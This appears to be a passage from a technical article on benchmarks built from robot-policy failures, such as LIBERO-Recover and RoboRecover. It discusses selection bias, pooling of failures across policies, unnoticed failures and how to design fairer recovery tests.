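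Small differences in these results deserve little weight. The policies π0 and OpenVLA-OFT have identical published scores at all four levels of the largest group and at three other points, which may be a copying error. All six policies scored zero at the hardest level of that group, so those scenarios can't distinguish between them.

Four people also used a SpaceMouse to record 3,184 recoveries from 413 failures that Liu and colleagues kept out of the test. Adding these recordings to the training data raised GR00T-N1.5's average recovery score from 17.8% to 21.2%, but its success rate on ordinary tasks barely changed, from 86.5% to 87.2%. OpenVLA-OFT also recovered more often, but its success rate on ordinary tasks fell slightly, from 97.1% to 96.6%. So a policy can improve on a test built from failures without becoming noticeably better at ordinary tasks.

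### RoboRecover: the same deviation for every policy

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RoboRecover*, built 1,000 scenarios on LIBERO and another 1,000 on RoboTwin, a set of simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. Each platform has 800 scenarios for training and 200 for testing. As in DeepMind's Standardised Test Suite, a program replays a recording and then hands over to the policy being tested, but here the handover comes at a point where things have gone wrong. In the reconstructed scene, the gripper and objects must be within 2 mm of their original positions.

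The table shows the results for six policies on the LIBERO test scenarios.

| Policy | Success from nominal starts | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| UnifoLM | 98.83% | 48.00% |
| Cosmos-Policy | 97.83% | 52.10% |
| Fast-WAM | 96.83% | 54.00% |
| π0.5 | 94.17% | 64.40% |
| Being-H0.5 | 91.67% | 46.80% |
| π0 | 85.17% | 37.80% |

UnifoLM, which was first, swaps places with π0.5, which was fourth. π0.5 now leads Fast-WAM by 10.4 points, which is more than the margin of error (95% interval 2.4 to 18.3). The order of the next three policies is uncertain.

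The recovery rates don't measure how often these robots would recover from mistakes in ordinary use. Before accepting a scenario, Li and colleagues had four policies attempt it five times each and kept it only if between 2 and 18 of the 20 attempts succeeded. This removed scenarios that nearly every policy or almost none could handle. The filter avoids the rows of zeros in LIBERO-Recover, but it also partly determines the average score. The four policies used for screening were also among the six in the final test.

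The starting point also affects the score. When π0.5 began 30 steps earlier, before the deviation had fully developed, its score rose from 64.4% to 74.0%. In a smaller trial, even a person who took over at the original recovery point finished only 82% of 50 scenarios.

### How badly policies do on their own failures

RoboRecover's RoboTwin scenarios can be used to check directly for the bias in the example with A and B, because they all come from natural failures and it is known which policy produced each one. The four policies that produced the failures recovered from only 15–20% of their own. For each policy's set of failures, the best of the five other policies recovered from 58–70%. Choosing the best of five exaggerates the gap, but the other five still averaged 45–56%.

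Part of the gap comes from how Li and colleagues chose the scenarios. A failure entered the collection because its source policy hadn't recovered from it, and stayed only if at least two screening attempts succeeded. Whatever the cause of the gap, a policy loses points in the comparison for each of its own failures in the test, and 83 of the 200 scenarios came from SmolVLA while 24 came from X-VLA.

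SmolVLA's overall recovery rate was 33.0%, but it was about 44% on failures from the other three sources. Leaving each policy's own failures out of its score doesn't change the order of the six policies, but it shrinks SmolVLA's distance from the leader, LingBot-VA, from 26 points to 15. LingBot-VA supplied none of the failures, so its score was never lowered by its own.

On LIBERO, the bias can reverse a ranking. Only 42 of the 200 test scenarios are natural failures, and on these Cosmos-Policy recovered 70.5% of the time and π0.5 58.1%. But 12 of the 42 came from π0.5, which recovered 30% of the time on those, compared with 91.7% for Cosmos-Policy. On the other 30, π0.5 leads by about 69% to 62%. Thirty scenarios are too few to settle which policy is better, but the reversal shows how much a dozen of a policy's own failures can lower its score.

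### What pooling fixes and what it leaves

Pooling makes the comparison fair in the example with A and B. The engineers collect 300 failures from each agent, which gives 300 situations of type X and 300 of type Y, and both agents score 70%. However, the pooled test is no harder than the original 1,000 situations. The agents' weaknesses are equal and opposite, so combining the two sets restores the original balance between X and Y.

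Suppose a third agent, C, usually fails in situations of another type, Z, which A and B always handle. The pool contains no situations of type Z, so it doesn't test C's main weakness. An agent that contributed no failures to a pool therefore has an advantage over those that did.

Pooling also helps less when the sources resemble each other. All six policies tested in LIBERO-Recover use a Qwen vision-language model as their base, and most are close relatives of the policies that supplied the failures. If such models share a weakness, the pool will contain many examples of it, and a policy with a different base may look better than it is. Phang and colleagues found that models do worse when the adversary shares their base, which suggests that this is a real risk, though nobody has measured it for these robots.

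There is also no neutral way to weight the scenarios in a pool. On RoboTwin, LingBot-VA ranks first if every scenario counts equally, but Fast-WAM ranks first if the nine failure categories count equally. With equal category weights, a category with only two scenarios determines a ninth of the score.

Pooling still seems worthwhile, because different policies fail in different places. Picking the best of the six policies for each scenario in hindsight would give a success rate of 95.6% on RoboTwin and 91.8% on LIBERO, compared with 59.5% and 64.4% for the best single policy. Choosing in hindsight benefits from lucky runs, so the true potential is lower, but few scenarios are beyond all six policies.

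### Failures that nobody records

A takeover requires somebody to notice the failure. Suppose a robot drops 100 cups and puts another 100 in the wrong cupboard. Its supervisor notices 90 of the drops but only 20 of the misplaced cups, because the robot's movements look smooth when it misplaces a cup. Misplaced cups make up half of the failures but only 18% of the takeovers. A new policy that drops fewer cups and misplaces more of them could do well on a test built from these takeovers but perform worse in actual use.

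Using a program to identify failures avoids the problem of human inattention, but the program detects only what it was written to check. RoboRecover's natural scenarios come from runs that failed the original task. If a robot knocks over a lamp while putting a book on the shelf, its run may still pass the check and so never become a candidate scenario.

People also avoid some situations. In the Playhouse, they gave easier instructions to weaker agents. Somebody who has seen a computer-use agent ruin two spreadsheets will probably stop asking it to edit them, so takeovers involving spreadsheets may become rarer because the agent edits spreadsheets so badly. Asking people for tasks they expect to be hard, as DeepMind did for its 162 challenging scenarios, helps only with weaknesses that somebody already suspects.

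Li and colleagues tried two ways to fill such gaps on LIBERO, where good policies rarely got into certain kinds of trouble. Operators deliberately steered the robot into some of those situations, then finished the task to prove recovery was possible. In other runs, a program added random errors to the robot's movements during the first 150 steps. These methods produced 158 of the 200 LIBERO test scenarios. They cover situations that natural failures miss, but some may be situations that no working robot would get into. Without these scenarios, π0.5 would not rank first overall.

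### Building a fairer test

The simplest precaution against luck is to repeat the runs. Engineers can use one set of runs to choose the situations, then score every agent, including the one that supplied the failures, on new runs of those situations. An improved version should have to beat the old version's score from the new runs rather than the zero the old version got when the tests were chosen.

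A pooled test should take a similar number of failures from each source, so that one agent doesn't face 83 of its own failures while another faces 24. Publishing each agent's score on each source's failures, as Li and colleagues did, lets readers leave out an agent's own failures and check whether the ranking changes. Adding an agent with a different base model will probably broaden the pool more than adding another version of an agent already in it.

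The test should also include random scenarios, scored separately from the hard ones. A sample of 200 ordinary tasks would be enough to detect a large loss of ordinary skill, like the one in FailPoint-X.

Reviewing a random sample of runs without takeovers can also show how many failures supervisors miss. Two people review the same recordings separately. Suppose one finds 40 failures, the other finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The second person caught half of the first person's failures, which suggests they caught about half of all the failures, so the total would be about 60. Together the reviewers found 50, so about 10 remain. The true total is probably higher, because some failures are hard for anyone to see.

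Some failures should be kept out of training and reserved for testing, or agents will learn the answers to the test. Everything from one failure has to go into the same set, either training or test, because two moments from the same run produce nearly identical test questions. Holding out failures doesn't remove selection bias, because both sets come from the same agents and supervisors.

Finally, each edition of a test needs a date and a list of the agents whose failures it uses. Agents improve and developers train on known weaknesses, so an old edition gradually stops revealing new ones. If engineers keep the old editions, as DeepMind advised for its suite, they can run a few agents on both old and new editions to see whether a lower score means a worse agent or a harder test.
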